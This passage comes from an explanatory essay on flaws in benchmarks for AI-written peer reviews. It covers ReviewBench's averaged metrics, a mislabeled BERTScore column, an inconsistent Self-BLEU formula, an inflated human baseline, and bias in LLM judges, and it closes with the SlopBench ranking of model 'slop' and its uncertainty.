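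One way to even this out is to rescale each column so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. By our calculation, ReviewAgents and Claude would keep the first two places, but DeepSeek-R1 would fall from third to fifth and GLM-4 would rise from sixth to fourth. This version isn't clearly better, because it stretches the small differences in SPICE, which may be mostly noise, and every score changes when someone adds a new best or worst system.

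The average agrees with the consistency rating better than any single column does, at 0.88. Averaging several imperfect measures can cancel some of their errors. The rescaled version reaches 0.77, but nine systems are too few to show that either set of weights is better.

ReviewAgents' first place in the overall score depends on the BERT sentiment column, which measures whether two reviews are similarly positive or negative. ReviewAgents leads Claude by 1.32 points overall, and this column contributes 1.58 points in its favour. Without the column, Claude averages 56.69, GPT-4o 56.45 and ReviewAgents 56.39.

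The BERT column also determined how many reviewers ReviewAgents uses. Gao and colleagues tested one to six and chose three, which had the highest overall score. Going from one reviewer to three raised the BERT score from 31.67 to 44.71 but lowered both diversity scores and ROUGE-L. Without the BERT column, a single reviewer has the best average, at 57.20 compared with 56.39 for three. Extra reviewers may still be worthwhile if they make the verdict more accurate, but the overall score is poor evidence for that.

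### Columns that are not what they seem

The paper calls the BERT column "BERTScore", but the score depends on how far apart the machine's review and the human one are in sentiment. A reader who knows the usual metric would take DeepSeek-R1's 48.13, the highest in the column, as evidence that its reviews were closest to the human ones in meaning.

The VADER column is supposed to measure the same kind of consistency, yet the two columns rank the systems very differently. We calculated a correlation of only 0.13 between them, and DeepSeek-R1 comes first on one and eighth on the other. VADER's scores saturate on long texts, which may be why every system gets between 81 and 87. A distance should be 0 for identical texts, but the human row has 100, so the researchers must have converted distances into scores with a formula they do not give.

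The paper does give a formula for inverse Self-BLEU, 2 − Self-BLEU, but it cannot produce the values in the table. If Self-BLEU lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 1 and 2, or between 100 and 200 as a percentage, whereas the table's values run from 55.70 to 89.84.

The formula may be a misprint for 1 − Self-BLEU, in which case Llama 3.1 8B has a Self-BLEU of 0.44. The researchers could also have divided 2 − Self-BLEU by 2 to keep the score below 100, in which case the model's Self-BLEU is 0.89. The order of the systems is the same either way. But the second formula subtracts only half of Self-BLEU, so this column has half as much influence on the overall score as it would under the usual formula.

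The paper also describes Self-BLEU as comparing a text with its "multiple variants", but it does not state how many variants were used, and that number affects the score. It is even less clear what the variants of a human review would be.

### The human row

The human row has an overall score of 98.39, far above the best model's 54.72, and Gao and colleagues conclude that a gap remains between language models and people. People may well write better reviews, but this score is weak evidence that they do. A ROUGE-L of 100 requires the same words in the same order as the reference, so each human review must have served as its own reference. The five columns in which the human row has 100 contribute 71 of its 98 points.

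A useful human baseline would measure how well one person's review agrees with another's. If a second human reviewer had scored the same as ReviewAgents on those five columns, the human average would be 56.8, and the gap would shrink from 44 points to 2.

Published comparisons suggest that human agreement is indeed low. *Beyond Imitation* scored human reviews of the same paper against one another and found an average BERTScore of about 12 to 18, on a scale where identical texts get 100. (This is the usual metric, and such low values suggest that the researchers rescaled it.)

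Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms instead of whole texts. They split human and machine-written reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 points. On average, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first reviewer's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. By this measure, an AI reviewer agrees with a person about as much as another person does.

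The comparison may even understate how often AI reviewers raise the same points as others, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five points per review. The AI reviewers made 4.2 points on average, while human reviewers made 8.8 and so had more chances to match someone else's point.

### Agreement with people and finding errors

Even a perfect measure of agreement would reward the wrong thing if a good review should find problems that other reviewers missed. *Beyond Imitation* tested this by inserting contradictions into papers and checking which review systems noticed them. AgentReview, a system that simulates the whole reviewing process, had the highest text similarity to human reviews. The paper's own system, MLR, scored fairly low on most of the similarity metrics but found more than 70% of the contradictions in papers' main claims. That was about four times as many as the next best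 system in the main comparison, which included AgentReview.

Part of MLR's advantage came from its underlying model. MLR used Claude, while the other systems used OpenAI models, and one of those systems improved considerably when the researchers switched it to Claude. A language model wrote the contradictions, which may make them easier to notice than real mistakes. MLR's lead was smaller on withdrawn papers with real errors, at 26% against 18% for AgentReview under the looser of two matching rules.

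AgentReview would have ranked first by text similarity to human reviews, but its verdicts did not match the human ones either. GPT-4.1 read each review without its score and estimated what score the reviewer would give. For AgentReview, these estimates had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.20 with the real human scores at three conferences, compared with 0.43 to 0.59 for MLR.

Generated reviews can also resemble human ones in form. ReviewAgents was trained on more than 142,000 human reviews and meta-reviews, rearranged into a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and a conclusion. Training raised the underlying model's ROUGE-L from 13.90 to 19.27, though some of the gain may come from merging several reviews. The gain could also partly reflect better judgement, but a model that had learned only the usual headings and phrases would score higher too.

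### How to compare systems fairly

Every system should write reviews of about the same length, for instance by making the same number of points or staying within the same word limit. Cutting finished reviews to equal length is worse, because the weaknesses often come near the end and would be lost. Self-BLEU also requires the same number of reviews per paper from each system.

ReviewBench gives training details for ReviewAgents, including the learning rate, but not the temperature at which each system generated its reviews. A higher temperature can raise both diversity scores without improving the reviews. Using and reporting one temperature for all systems helps, though the same value can affect two models differently.

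Wang and colleagues used a more thorough method. They ran each system at a range of settings and plotted its diversity against its quality to get a curve instead of a single point. If one system's text looks more diverse and another's looks better written, the curves show whether the first system would match the second at a different setting. A system is clearly better only if its text is more diverse at the same quality.

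A paper should give the version and settings of every scoring program. ReviewBench names the library it used for ROUGE but doesn't give the version or state whether the library removed word endings, which can change the score. For a less standard calculation, such as a distance between sentiment scores, readers need the code or the exact formula.

Each score should keep its own column, with a name that describes the calculation, because an average can hide important differences. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists judged whether each criticism in a review was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. A GPT-5.2 reviewer met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers were wrong more often than that person. Their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported,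 which more than made up for the errors in GPT-5.2's case. An editor who wants to spare authors false criticisms could reasonably prefer the human.

The table also needs a separate column for repetition between reviews. Distinct-4 values near 99 suggest that ReviewBench scored each review separately, which cannot detect a sentence that a system uses for every paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrase "how does the method handle" occurred in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews occurred for fewer than 1%.

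Baumann and colleagues also compared embeddings of whole reviews. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. The human figure serves as a baseline, since reviews for one conference will always have something in common.

ReviewBench places Claude 0.05 points above DeepSeek-R1. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points across papers (an invented but plausible figure), the average difference over 100 papers has a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 points, which is ten times the gap between the two models.

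Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw 100 papers at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and rank the systems on that sample. They repeat this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of a system's ranks form an interval. They should score all systems on the same draw each time, because some papers are harder to review than others.

If a paper has four human reviews, scoring each against the other three gives a human baseline. The machine's review should also be scored against sets of three, because the best match among four references is usually higher than among three. Scoring each review against human reviews of a different paper also helps. It shows how much of the score comes from the general language of reviewing, as the test of Reddit answers against unrelated questions did for ROUGE-L.

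An automatic score needs to be checked against human ratings on the same task, because good results on captions or translations are weak evidence about peer reviews. Wang and colleagues show that this is true even of recent scores. Their mixed system and an ordinary instruction-trained model had nearly equal automatic quality scores, 5.85 and 5.93. On one of the two datasets they tested, four expert annotators gave the mixed system 4.04 out of 5 and the ordinary model 2.83.

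### Replacing overlap scores with a judge

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TreeReview* that ROUGE and BERTScore miss the qualities that matter in a review. They instead have Gemini 2.5 Pro score reviews on eight qualities, such as technical depth and specificity. ReviewBench includes a tournament in which GPT-4o picks which of two reviews is closer to the human one in content and form. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, to reduce the effect of position. But GPT-4o is also one of the competitors, and judging form again rewards a system trained to write in the usual format.

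Judges can favour particular kinds of writing, and such biases are common in scores for peer reviews. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) had language models reword 674 human reviews without changing what they said about the paper. It then scored the originals and the 4,044 rewritten versions with 29 metrics meant to measure a review's content. Scores changed significantly on 23 of the metrics, though with thousands of reviews even a tiny change can be statistically significant. It is more worrying that only six metrics met the study's standard for robustness. Any such bias could decide a comparison between human and machine-written reviews, which differ in style throughout.

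An LLM judge with detailed criteria can agree well with experts. For 120 papers, *ReviewGrounder* compared such a judge's scores with experts' ratings and found a ρ of 0.79. All the reviews came from one system, so the result shows that the scores can separate that system's better reviews from its worse ones, but not that they would rank different systems correctly.

### A 2026 ranking with its uncertainty

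In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) followed several of these rules to rank 18 recent models by how much "slop" they write, meaning the stiff, repetitive prose that many readers associate with AI. Each model got the same 112 tasks, such as writing an email that declines a discount, and answered each up to ten times, for a total of 19,928 texts.

They measured four habits:

- exceeding the length that the task asked for
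- starting repeated answers to one task with the same five words
- writing paragraphs of more uniform length than people do
- overusing certain phrases and punctuation, compared with human texts from before ChatGPT

The overall score weights these habits at 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. As in ReviewBench, the column with the widest range has the most influence. Scores for repeated openings ranged over 66 points, and scores for the other three habits ranged over about 17 points each.

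Roongta and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the weights by drawing 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large had the worst score in 97% of the draws, and Kimi K2.6 had the best in 58%. No draw kept all 18 models in the published order. They also resampled the tasks 500 times, and only Mistral Large's 95% interval covered a single rank. The data therefore support the claim that Mistral Large did worst on these tasks, but not a claim about which model came seventh, for example.

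Slashy, the start-up behind the study, also runs a website that ranks the same models with a different formula, in which visitors' votes make up 40% of the score. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.21, and the website's worst model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is tenth worst in the paper.

Unusual outputs can also distort an average. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst length score, 19.2, even though its typical answer was well under the limit. Three of its 1,120 answers ran to more than 2,000 words for a task that asked for at most 70. With a cap on the penalty for each answer, the score would have been 8.3.

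The study also tested whether more varied vocabulary is a sign of more human writing. It used a measure of variety designed to depend less on length than Distinct-1 does, and every model scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. Roongta and colleagues therefore dropped vocabulary from the ranking. In ReviewBench, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o also exceed the human Distinct-4, but the benchmark still treats a higher value as better.

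The comparison has limitations. The researchers used each provider's default settings and did not record the temperature. They accessed some models, including the best and the worst, through other companies' services, which may run them differently. The human texts were old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, so they show what people usually write but not how people would have done these tasks.

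The check against human judgement was inconclusive. Visitors to the website saw two texts without the models' names and picked the sloppier one. The human and automatic scales run in opposite directions, so agreement would give a clearly negative correlation, but Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was −0.07. With 18 models, the 95% interval ran from −0.52 to 0.41. When Roongta and colleagues simulated votes for 18 equally sloppy models, the ratings spread almost as widely as the real ones. They estimate that narrowing the interval to about ±0.3 would take 46 models, however many people vote.
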